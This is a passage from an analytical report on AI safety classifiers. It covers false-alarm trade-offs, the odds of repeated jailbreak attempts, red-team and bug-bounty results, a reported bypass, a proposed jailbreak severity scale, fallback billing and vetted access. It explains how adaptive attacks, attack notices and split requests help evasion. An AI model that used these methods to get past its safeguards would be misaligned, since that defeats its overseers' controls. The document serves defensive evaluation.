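For cybersecurity, MacRumors (2026) reported that Claude Code users should see around 60% fewer false alarms with Fable 5.1. The size of the improvement depends on the baseline, because the July classifier had already raised the number of false alarms in routine coding. If it had raised them by half (an invented figure), a 60% cut from the July level would be only a 40% cut from the launch level. Anthropic's system card compares false alarms with those of Fable 5 at launch but doesn't give the 60% figure.

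The test on defensive sessions from Opus 4.7 and 4.8 supports the direction of the change. The sessions covered tasks such as secure coding, patching known flaws and responding to attacks. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 blocked significantly less of this work than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, a smaller model. All of these tasks were already in the benign tier under Fable 5, so a narrower scope can't explain the drop in blocking. Either the classifier got better at recognising defensive work, or Anthropic moved the threshold.

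Blocks on defensive searches for vulnerabilities also fell from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, but much of the drop comes from the new rule allowing source-code searches. Fable 5.1 also did slightly better than Opus 5 did at launch, though Anthropic says the difference is likely within noise.

The evidence on recall is better here than for the biology revision. Anthropic reported near-perfect recall for Fable 5.1's classifiers, and an automated attacker had about as much trouble with Fable 5.1 as with Fable 5. Anthropic therefore probably reduced false alarms without a large loss of recall on plainly harmful requests. But recall could still have fallen slightly, and a near-perfect score doesn't show how well the classifiers handle cases near the boundary.

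Two other models show how such a loss can occur. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 permits defensive searches in source code with "only a small reduction" in blocks on searches in compiled binaries. Its overall coverage of harmful requests was nearly the same as Fable 5's. Sonnet 5 also blocks less defensive coding than Fable 5.1, but its safeguards don't catch all the binary searches that Anthropic wants to stop. A user would probably prefer Sonnet 5's low false-alarm rate and might not know that it came partly from failing to block those searches.

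### Making each false alarm cheaper

A provider can also reduce the harm from each false alarm without changing the false-alarm rate. Anthropic did this in biology by replacing Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 as Fable 5's fallback model. Opus 5 scored more than twice as high as Opus 4.8 on FrontierBench overall, and higher than Fable 5. A user whose harmless biology request triggers the fallback may now lose very little.

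When an agent's request is flagged, the provider can route it to the fallback model instead of returning an error that ends the task. It can also record the switch in the answer, so a program or an evaluator doesn't have to search a separate log. These changes don't affect recall and would have prevented several of the problems that users and testers described.

Returning to the strong model after one switched answer would also help, but it gives an attacker more chances to try again in the same conversation. A stronger fallback model gives more help to honest users who trigger the classifier by mistake, but also to malicious users it catches. In biology, Anthropic judges that Opus 5 can't help a malicious user as much as Fable 5 can, but the gap may be small. In Anthropic's automated tests of chemical and biological risk, Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 and sometimes slightly better,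 although Anthropic cites other evidence that Mythos 5 is stronger. In cybersecurity, Anthropic kept Opus 4.8 as the fallback, so a programmer who triggers a false alarm there still gets that weaker model.

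## Testing against deliberate evasion

The recall figures so far describe the share of harmful requests a classifier catches when each one is sent once. An attacker whose request triggers the switch can reword it and try again, so the provider also needs to know the probability that at least one attempt will get through.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

The formula for false alarms in a session also applies to repeated evasion attempts. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of passing the classifier, the chance that at least one of 400 passes is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 98%. A classifier with 99% recall would therefore do well on a fixed test set but almost certainly miss at least one attempt by someone who tried 400 times.

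Fable 5's classifiers have a comparable record on ExploitBench, a benchmark in which a model tries to write exploits for known browser flaws. They flagged 407 of 410 runs, according to Anthropic's Fable 5 system card. The benchmark doesn't test evasion, but if every run had the same 0.7% chance of escaping a flag, 400 runs would still produce at least one escape 95% of the time. The flags came after 27 turns on average, so Fable 5 could do some of the work before Opus 4.8 took over.

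Real attempts are not independent, which can raise or lower the attacker's chances. Suppose 1% of approaches always get past the classifier and the rest never do. The average miss rate is still 1%, but an attacker who sends 400 versions of one approach has only a 1% chance of success. An attacker who tries 20 approaches, 20 times each, has an 18% chance.

Attackers also learn from failure, and a visible notice of the switch helps them by confirming which attempts failed. If the chance of success stayed at 0.1% per attempt, an attacker would have a 33% chance of succeeding at least once in 400 attempts. If it started at 0.1% and rose by 0.1 percentage points after every 40 attempts, that chance would be 89%. A fixed test set measures only the average miss rate, not how many different approaches an attacker has or how fast the attacker improves.

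Limiting how many flags an account can receive makes the search harder. Suppose the provider closes an account at its fifth flag, and each attempt again has an independent 1% chance of passing. One account then gives the attacker a 4.9% chance of success. The attacker needs 14 accounts for an even chance and 80 for a 98% chance. That may not deter someone who can open accounts for free, but it is a serious obstacle if each account requires proof of identity. The limit helps most while the attacker is still searching, because someone who has found a disguise that works may not trigger another flag. As the earlier example of heavy users showed, such a limit also locks out some honest users.

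In its launch announcement for Fable 5, Anthropic says that completely preventing universal jailbreaks is probably impossible. It aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale. The effort needed for a first successful jailbreak is a better measure of that aim than a miss rate, and most published tests report effort in hours or attempts.

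### Tests of Fable 5

Anthropic's testers looked for universal jailbreaks and for task-specific ones, which get the model to complete a single cyber task. Anthropic chose tasks that its older Opus 4.6 and 4.7 models could usually complete, so that a failure would reflect the safeguards and not a lack of skill. Anthropic reports these results from before the June launch:

| Test | Who ran and paid for it | Effort | Result |
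|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty, on Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, a security company, ran it with Anthropic, which paid the rewards | About 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours | Two task-specific jailbreaks, none universal |
| Private bug bounty, on Fable 5 | The same | 2,000 submissions | No successful jailbreak |
| UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) | A government body, testing at its own discretion | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single questions and some steps of longer tasks |
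| Automated attacker | Anthropic | Up to 400 turns per run | Completed 5% of tasks |
| Trajectory Labs | Anthropic's contractor | Five days adapting one attack, and about five seeking a universal one | One browser exploit and several simpler tasks, no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | Anthropic's contractor | About 20 hours on one ransomware task | No success |
| ALICE | Anthropic's contractor | Not stated | No task completed, but inconsistent blocking of borderline requests |

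Anthropic's launch announcement says that more than 1,000 hours of bounty testing produced no universal jailbreak. Participants tested Opus 4.8, which ran the same classifier as Fable 5 and a probe trained on the same data. The contractors also worked mostly on a version of Opus 4.8. The results are useful evidence about the classifier, but a probe for Fable 5 could have different weaknesses because each probe reads the activations of one model.

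Bounty participants also had no API access, so they couldn't automate their attacks heavily, and they couldn't return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. Anthropic's automated attacker could go back, and it completed 57% of the tasks on Opus 4.8 with that model's ordinary safeguards, but 5% on Fable 5. This drop is probably the best evidence that the new safeguards helped. Anthropic doesn't consider the remaining 5% a significant weakness, because some of the tasks were simple and dual-use.

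Participants in the private bounty attacked Fable 5 itself, but the bounty was small. If submissions were independent, 2,000 failures would support a success rate below 0.15%. At a rate of 0.15%, an attacker with 400 attempts would still have a 45% chance of succeeding at least once.

UK AISI's result suggests that the attackers' skill matters more than the number of attempts. Within hours, its specialists had a jailbreak that worked on single questions. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model through several steps of a malicious task, but not reliably through a complete long one. UK AISI called these results interim and warned against judging the safeguards' robustness by the time taken. At launch, it was still modifying the attack in ways that might make it work on complete tasks. Anthropic said it expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack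 by top experts, and this partial success came close to the lower end of that range.

An unnamed outside partner found that Fable 5 complied with none of its harmful single-turn requests, with or without 30 publicly known jailbreaks. UK AISI, however, developed its own attack and got answers to single questions. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), an outside study of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, found that fixed attacks almost always failed and that most successes came from attacks that adapted as they went. A provider that tests only known jailbreaks will therefore overestimate how well its classifier resists evasion.

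### Tests of Fable 5.1

For Fable 5.1, Anthropic ran an updated version of its automated attacker eight times against each model. The attacker is a language model without safety training. It can make 400 calls to the model under test, is told when a call is blocked, and can rewind to try something else. A program then checks whether the attacker achieved its goal, which is more reliable than judging whether an answer looks dangerous. Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5. Anthropic had replaced two tasks with seven new ones and upgraded a grader, so the new scores aren't comparable with June's 5%.

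Anthropic also contracted Trajectory Labs and 10a Labs again. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to reproduce exploits for publicly documented flaws, sending more than 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak and got no complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. 10a Labs ran more than 6,700 automated and manual prompts and obtained nothing that an attacker could turn into a weapon.

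Gray Swan tested Fable 5.1 with its own automated attacker and tasks. The system card doesn't say who paid for this work, and Gray Swan also runs Anthropic's bug bounty, so it isn't completely independent. On 24 files of vulnerable code, the attacker got the model to identify the flaws and sometimes to demonstrate them, which Anthropic permits, but not to write a working exploit. The attacker also sought information on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use queries, and got useful information on two, both dual-use. By the sample-size arithmetic used earlier, no successes in 100 harmful queries supports only a claim that fewer than 3% would succeed.

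In four sessions, Trajectory Labs built a working exploit by combining answers that Anthropic's policy permits with work from a less capable model. The classifier made no mistake on any of those answers taken individually, so a provider whose classifier has perfect recall on individual requests could still contribute to an attack.

Since an attacker can spread such requests over several conversations, the provider has to look for patterns across an account's history, and possibly across accounts. Anthropic gives this as another reason for storing traffic for 30 days. But an account's history doesn't include what the user does with another company's model, so the provider will still miss some combinations.

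How much this matters depends on how much Fable 5.1 added beyond what a weaker model could do alone. Anthropic expects that less capable models could produce comparable results unaided, which would mean Fable 5.1 added little. That is plausible for well-known flaws, but Anthropic states it as an expectation, not a test result. Running the weaker model alone on the same four tasks for the same number of hours would help settle the question.

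### The June 2026 episode

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Within three days, the US government had learned of the Amazon researchers' report, in which Fable 5 identified vulnerabilities and demonstrated one exploit. Amazon invests in Anthropic and hosts its models. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among the technology leaders who had raised security concerns that week, according to a Reuters report in the Straits Times, *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026). Tech Times' *Amazon Triggered Claude Fable 5 Shutdown* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, said that Jassy alerted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then issued the directive.

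The export controls took effect on 12 June, and Anthropic suspended both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then spent two weeks reviewing the report with the government, Amazon and others. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after reviewing national security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 returned the next day.

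It came back with the new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. Anthropic didn't publish how many more false alarms the classifier causes in routine coding, so outsiders can't weigh them against the benefit. The 99% figure is good evidence that Anthropic closed the reported gap, but it covers only one technique and doesn't show how the classifier would do against an attacker who keeps changing that technique.

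Anthropic maintains that the bypass was minor. In its view, the technique reached only the safety margin and involved "routine defensive cybersecurity work". Its main evidence is that weaker models matched the results, as described earlier.

In *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier calls Fable 5 the "supposed safe version" of Anthropic's earlier Mythos Preview model and says that people bypassed its restriction on creating cyberattacks within days. The government evidently thought the report serious enough to restrict the model before the review was complete. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation later tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

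Schneier is right that a safeguard failed soon after launch, and Anthropic's tests are convincing evidence that the answers in the report added little danger. The tests are weaker evidence about the technique itself, because it was tried on vulnerabilities that weaker models can also find. Those results don't show whether it would work on vulnerabilities that only Fable 5 can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capability unique to its strongest models, but it hasn't published tests on harder targets.

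The exploit demonstration is also hard to reconcile with the safety margin. The scope Anthropic published after the episode puts exploit development in the high-risk dual-use tier, which the classifiers are supposed to block. Calling the demonstration minor makes sense when judging by uplift, meaning how much it would help an attacker, but not when judging by the kind of task requested.

### A severity scale for jailbreaks

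In June, companies and governments had no agreed way to say how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since proposed a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The draft that Anthropic published scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models.
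- Breadth is how many different offensive tasks it works on.
- Ease of weaponisation is higher when turning the technique into an attack takes less effort and skill.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

The sum of the scores gives a provisional level, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the level is CJS-0 regardless of the other scores.

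Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability made public in December 2021, to show why capability gain matters. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw at a time when no other tool could would have been serious. The same jailbreak would now rate CJS-0 because every scanner detects the flaw. A rating can therefore fall when another company releases a better model, so the provider should record the date of each rating and the tools it used for comparison.

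Adding the scores can hide important differences between jailbreaks. Suppose one jailbreak scores 4 for capability gain and 0 for breadth, while another scores 2 on both. If their other scores match, they get the same provisional level, although the first might produce one devastating exploit and the second many mediocre ones. Anthropic partly deals with this by treating the provisional level as a minimum, which assessors can raise if a single output is dangerous enough, if no fix is available soon, or if the jailbreak becomes worse in combination with others.

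Anthropic plans to use the scale to decide how to respond to new jailbreaks. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as those being used against power grids or banks, it would begin deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirmed the severity. It is also setting up a team to monitor reports around the clock. The proposal doesn't set deadlines for less severe jailbreaks.

The cost rule can help with those. Suppose a retrained classifier stops a jailbreak but raises the false-alarm rate by 0.1 percentage points, adding about 1,000 false alarms per million requests. With S − W at 12,000 times D, as in the earlier examples, the change is worthwhile if it prevents at least one harmful answer per 12 million requests. If the jailbreak gives no uplift, S − W is zero and no number of prevented answers justifies the change. A provider could still record the technique and use it as training data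 for the next planned update.

Based on Anthropic's own test results, the Amazon bypass would probably have scored zero for capability gain and therefore been rated CJS-0. That rating alone would not have warranted the July classifier. The scale probably would not have prevented the export controls, because the government would have had to accept Anthropic's assessment of capability gain or make its own within days. The scale would be more useful in such a dispute if someone other than the developer did the scoring.

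The levels also affect how to read test results. Anthropic says it has found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5, Fable 5.1 or Opus 5, but that doesn't rule out jailbreaks at CJS-3, the level below. Opus 5 has the same cyber safeguards as Fable 5, except that Anthropic allows it to search source code for vulnerabilities, so a flaw in one model's safeguards may affect others too. A provider that retunes one classifier in response to a jailbreak should test that jailbreak on every model with a similar classifier.

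### Switches caused by text the user did not write

Evasion tests check whether harmful requests can avoid the switch to the weaker model. But because the classifiers also read files and web content, a document the user was sent or a page an agent opened could cause a harmless session to switch. This could happen by accident, or because someone planted the text to disrupt the user's work. None of the red-team results above measure how often it happens.

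Agents are the most exposed because they read so much outside material. If each page has an independent 0.1% chance of triggering the classifier, an agent that reads 200 pages has an 18% chance of at least one switch. Defensive security work probably carries a higher risk because incident reports and malware samples contain the kind of content the classifier is trained to detect.

Lowering the threshold to catch more attackers also makes switches triggered by outside content more common. Ignoring outside content would prevent these switches but leave attackers an obvious gap, so the classifier has to read it. A provider could score the user's instructions and the outside content separately, and require some sign of harmful intent in the instructions before switching the whole session. It could also avoid counting a flag against the account when only outside content caused it. Otherwise, an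 honest user could lose access to the strong model because of someone else's text.

A switch of this kind may also leave the session less secure. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5, which shares Fable 5's underlying model, had the best result so far on a Gray Swan benchmark of resistance to prompt injection. After a switch, Opus 4.8 has to handle the same untrusted content and may be easier to mislead. The difference is probably small, because Anthropic describes the two models as broadly comparable across its tests of such attacks. Still, a provider should include outside content in its tests of the fallback model, and measure how often harmless tasks trigger a switch when they involve material that only discusses attacks.

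## Running the switch: notices, billing, appeals and verified access

A notice that the model has changed helps honest users understand why an answer may be weaker than they expected, but it also shows attackers which attempts failed. In June 2026 Anthropic tried leaving out the notice for one kind of request, then dropped the idea almost immediately.

### Hidden limits on AI development work

Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5 listed the areas its classifiers covered and promised to tell users whenever a flagged request went to Opus 4.8. The 319-page system card, published the same day, 9 June, added an area that the announcement omitted: the development of frontier AI models. In that area, Anthropic would weaken Fable 5's answers without switching models or telling the user. To do this, it could rewrite the prompt, shift the model's internal activations in a chosen direction, or apply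 a light form of extra training. Willison (2026) quotes the original wording in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*.

Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The share could be much higher within those organisations. If together they sent 0.1% of all requests, about 30% of their requests would get a weakened answer. If they were heavy users and sent 1%, about 3% would.

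*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that, after a day of protest, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said it would make the safeguard visible. Flagged requests would go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as with flagged requests on cybersecurity and biology.

Anthropic explained that attackers can probe a visible safeguard, so it must be robust, which takes time, while a hidden one can be narrower and cause very few false positives (reproduced in Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026) gives the example of an automated attack, published by UK AISI, that keeps revising a prompt according to whether the classifier flags it. A slightly worse answer gives this kind of search much less information than a notice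 does.

The same essay asks why, if silence works better, Anthropic didn't use it for cyberattacks and biological weapons. One possible answer is that Anthropic can measure what Opus 4.8 can do, while the help left in a deliberately weakened answer is harder to limit. Weakening a model as it runs can also go wrong. Anthropic says early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and signs of apparent distress in the model, though the version it launched did not increase those signs.

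Critics objected most to the loss of trust. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, argued in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that a model that becomes less intelligent without notice is "categorically misaligned", and asked why Anthropic hadn't used a visible downgrade. Safety researchers couldn't tell whether their work counted as frontier development. Users also couldn't report false alarms they couldn't see, so Anthropic would have lost the complaints that had helped it improve earlier classifiers.

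Hidden limits also undermine research results. If Fable 5 writes the code for a new training method and the experiment fails, the method may be bad, or a hidden limit may have made the code worse. The researcher can't rule out the limit. Evaluators face the same uncertainty with benchmark scores. They could search Claude Code's logs for answers by Opus 4.8, but the hidden limits would have left nothing to search for.

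Notifying users of a fallback doesn't settle every complaint. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic was using its best model for frontier research while limiting everyone else's use of it, and that is still true when users can see the fallback.

Anthropic warned in June that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. By September, it counted frontier AI development among the categories with its lowest false-positive rates. By Anthropic's own measure, making the safeguard visible didn't lead to a persistently high false-positive rate, so the case for hiding it looks weak. A provider can slow probing in other ways, such as limiting flags per account, without making honest users doubt every answer.

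### After a switch in Claude's apps

The conversation stays on the Opus model after the notice appears, and a user who wants to return to Fable 5 may have to edit the flagged message first. Editing the message won't help if a file or search result triggered the classifier, and a flagged memory could carry over into a new conversation.

According to Anthropic, users can turn off a setting called "Switch models when a message is flagged". A flag then pauses the conversation, and the user can edit the message and retry or send it unchanged to a weaker model. Turning the setting off suits someone who would rather rewrite a question than get a weaker answer, but it is a poor choice for an agent running overnight, which would stop and wait.

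According to Bricken and colleagues, a flag in Claude Code switches only the sub-agent that received it to the weaker model, and the rest of the session continues on Fable 5. A single coding job can therefore contain work by both models.

### Fallback in the API

In the API, a developer who hasn't set up fallback gets a response marked as a refusal, usually with a category such as "cyber", "bio" or "frontier_llm", according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. The response has a success status code, so software that checks only for errors will miss the refusal.

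A developer can let Anthropic choose the fallback model for each category or name up to three models to try in order. Several things can still go wrong:

- The setting applies to one request at a time. A retry button or a sub-agent that builds its own requests will return bare refusals unless the developer adds the setting there too.
- If the fallback model is overloaded or has reached its rate limit, the user gets the refusal.
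- Requests to extract the model's reasoning have no recommended fallback, so the developer has to change the prompt. An innocent instruction to fill in a "reasoning" field can trigger this category.

After a switch, the API sends later requests in that conversation directly to the fallback model for about an hour. Anthropic calls this sticky routing. This avoids the cost of attempts that the classifier would probably flag again, but it also prolongs the effect of a false alarm.

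### Logs and test scores

These are the main fields a developer should record.

| Field | Information it holds | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| `stop_reason` | Whether the final result was a refusal | Looking only for error codes |
| `stop_details.category` | The policy area of a final refusal | Assuming there is always a category |
| `model` | The model that produced the answer | Recording the requested model instead |
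| `fallback` block | The two models and the category that caused the switch | Expecting one on every answer from the fallback model |
| `usage.iterations` | Every attempt, with its model and token counts | Leaving it out of the log |

Sticky routing makes the fourth mistake serious. Suppose a classifier flags the third request in a ten-request conversation and the last seven follow within the hour. Only the third answer contains a fallback block, but the fallback model wrote eight of the ten, so counting blocks would give a fallback rate of 10% instead of 80%.

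UK AISI maintains Inspect, a widely used tool for testing models. By default, a task that ends in a refusal usually scores zero in Inspect, and the score looks the same as a real failure, according to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*. If an evaluator names fallback models, Inspect records which model answered and counts the switches in each task. Another setting turns refusals into errors, but the first refusal then stops the whole test unless the evaluator also changes how Inspect handles errors. UK AISI says the refusal category is missing after a successful fallback, but Anthropic's current documentation shows one, so the Inspect page is probably out of date on this point.

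When two models have answered, evaluators should publish both the score with fallback, which reflects what people can expect in Claude's apps, and the score with refusals counted as failures, which reflects what a developer gets from the API without fallback. They should also publish the fallback rate and the fallback model's own score. They can report results on the tasks that the strong model handled alone, but those are a selected set, so other models need to be scored on the same tasks. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the evaluators behind Agents' Last Exam did this.

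The Terminal-Bench results show why the extra figures matter. Anthropic reports scores of 88.0% for Mythos 5, 84.3% for Fable 5 and 82.7% for Opus 4.8. Fable 5 thus lost about 70% of Mythos 5's lead over Opus 4.8, although only about a fifth of its trials fell back to Opus 4.8. The classifiers may have fired on the tasks where the stronger model helps most, or changing models partway through a task may itself lower scores. Some of the gap could also be chance, since there were only 89 distinct tasks.

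Streaming can affect scores too. If the classifier fires partway through a streamed answer, the fallback model continues from the text already sent. Without streaming, the API discards the partial answer and the fallback model starts over. Evaluators should therefore state whether they used streaming.

### Who pays for a refusal

When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic did not charge for input if a classifier triggered a refusal before any output. By September it had begun charging for these refusals in biology, frontier AI development and reasoning extraction, but they remain free in cybersecurity. Anthropic says the charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, and that it chose categories with few false positives.

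If the classifier fires partway through an answer, the customer pays for the input and the text already produced, whichever category the classifier flagged. The customer also pays for the fallback model's answer, at that model's rates.

Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens at launch, according to Interconnects. A biologist whose request includes 100,000 tokens of uncached documents would pay $1 for a refusal, plus the price of the fallback answer. An attacker who sent 200,000 attempts of 1,000 tokens each would pay $2,000, which might stop a hobbyist but not a well-funded group. People with long documents pay the most per request, while an attacker who is only testing wordings can keep prompts short.

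Anthropic can also charge for flags on honest dual-use research, since it doesn't count those flags as false positives. The developer documentation warns that beneficial life-sciences work can trigger this category.

Anthropic covers one cost of switching. The API can cache a long conversation so that the customer doesn't pay full price to process it again, but each model needs its own cache. Under the launch terms that Bricken and colleagues describe, Anthropic charged for the fallback request as if the fallback model's cache already existed. At Opus 4.8's price, which is about half of Fable 5's, this reduced the input cost of 100,000 cached tokens from at least 62.5 cents to 5 cents.

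What subscribers pay also depends on their plan. Max includes Fable models, while Pro subscribers pay for them with usage credits, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan*. Evaluators who use Inspect can exceed their budget before the tool stops a test, because its cost estimate leaves out charged refusals when a fallback model answers.

### Appeals

A user who disagrees with a single switch can send feedback. Anthropic says it uses this feedback to narrow its classifiers, but it doesn't promise a decision. The formal routes in Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* are for more serious measures. A banned user can fill in an appeal form, a member of a paused organisation can request a review, and anyone who receives a warning can reply by email.

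Reviewing every switch individually would be impractical. Threshold B in the running example causes 9,999 false alarms per million requests, and reviewing those alone, at five minutes each, would take more than 800 hours. It makes more sense to sample the reports and save individual decisions for lasting restrictions. The reports still need independent grading, because an attacker can also report a correct flag as mistaken.

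OpenAI asks approved security users to contact support if it seems to have blocked clearly defensive work, with the exact message, the time and a redacted description of the task. People who keep triggering the classifier for legitimate reasons are better off verifying their identity than complaining repeatedly.

### How vetting changes the odds

Verified access gives a provider information that the text of a request doesn't contain. If harmful requests are 100 times rarer among vetted users, the odds of harm given the same evidence are about one hundredth of those for other users, by the base-rate correction described earlier.

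The table applies this to the three thresholds. The last three rows give the number of extra false alarms for each extra harmful request caught.

| | General users | Vetted users |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Share of flags at B that are correct | 0.94% | 0.0095% |
| From no switching to A | 12.5 | 1,250 |
| From A to B | 600 | 60,000 |
| From B to C | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

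If S − W is 12,000 times D, as before, the best threshold is C for general users and A for vetted users. A false alarm may also do more damage to a professional. If D is ten times as large for vetted users, S − W is only 1,200 times D, and the provider should stop switching their requests altogether.

This assumes that a flag is equally strong evidence in both groups, but a penetration tester's honest requests look much more like attacks than a general user's do. That further weakens the case for relying on text alone. If the classifier flags half of the testers' honest requests and 95% of harmful ones, a flag multiplies the odds of harm by only 1.9, compared with 95 for general users.

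Some uses should stay blocked even for vetted users. Anthropic, for example, prohibits extortion and mass destruction of data at every level of its cyber programme, because almost nobody has a legitimate reason to ask for help with them.

### The programmes on current terms

OpenAI began its Trusted Access for Cyber pilot in February 2026 and now calls the programme Daybreak. Anthropic replaced the single level of its Cyber Verification Program with three tiers in October. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and OpenAI's Daybreak help page set out the current terms. Anthropic also briefly describes a separate programme for life sciences.

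| Programme | Who can apply | What approval allows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response and checking suspected flaws |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids |
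| Anthropic, Life Sciences Verification Program | Organisations | Internal research with Anthropic's most capable models |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals of defensive work on some general models |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on more models, including Astra, and access to specialised cyber models |

All three of Anthropic's cyber tiers include Mythos 5.2, so even individuals on the lowest tier can use Anthropic's strongest publicly announced model for defensive work. OpenAI is more cautious with its strongest models. Daybreak Blue keeps the standard safeguards on Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, although OpenAI is working to reduce refusals on Astra for Blue users.

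OpenAI also keeps Daybreak off until the user or an administrator turns it on. Vetted users can then do ordinary work under the usual safeguards, which limits the damage if someone misuses the account. Anthropic turns access on automatically for individual and Team plans, but administrators of Enterprise and API accounts have to assign it to particular roles or workspaces.

Anthropic aims to answer Defense Access applications in two days and Red Team applications in two weeks, though Red Team applications are taking longer. It reviews Specialized Access applications with the US government and sets no target time for them. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

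### Objections to vetting

Vetting favours established organisations. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof can still apply for Red Team Access, but it needs a year-old business registration, at least two certified testers and evidence of recent client work. Freelance penetration testers can't apply as individuals. Anthropic's life-sciences programme is also only for organisations, so a biologist working alone can't join.

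Identity checks can exclude others, such as security researchers who work under pseudonyms or don't want an AI company to hold their documents. Anthropic requires individuals to show a government photo ID and may ask for a live selfie. These checks establish who someone is, which is only indirect evidence of what they intend.

Data retention is a harder problem for security firms because their requests may describe flaws that a client hasn't fixed. Stored requests help a provider detect misuse, but they would also be valuable to anyone who stole them. Anthropic requires retention for everyone in its cyber programme, except organisations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos models. It plans to let eligible organisations keep the data on infrastructure they control. OpenAI's Daybreak approval doesn't include zero retention, which is a separate arrangement.

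Stolen accounts could cancel the benefit of vetting. Suppose 1 in 1,000 vetted accounts is stolen, and a tenth of the requests from those accounts are harmful. If all accounts are equally active, 1 in 10,000 requests from vetted users is harmful, the same rate as among general users. Each harmful request could also do more damage, because a vetted account gets answers that an ordinary one doesn't.

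Both companies have therefore tightened their sign-in rules. OpenAI requires individual Daybreak users to have a physical security key. Anthropic makes Defense Access customers replace their API keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it will stop accepting long-lived keys and require sign-in methods that resist phishing. These measures make theft harder but don't stop an approved employee from misusing the access. Providers still have to monitor vetted accounts, and should look for sudden changes in behaviour as well as dangerous text.

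Anthropic can also share its strongest model's abilities by giving people the results without the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a scanner that runs Mythos 5 on a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested patches. The customer can't ask Mythos 5 to write an exploit. This should carry less risk than direct access, but a list of unpatched flaws would still help an attacker who managed to scan someone else's code. The scanner also can't replace direct access for a penetration tester, whose job includes showing that an exploit works.
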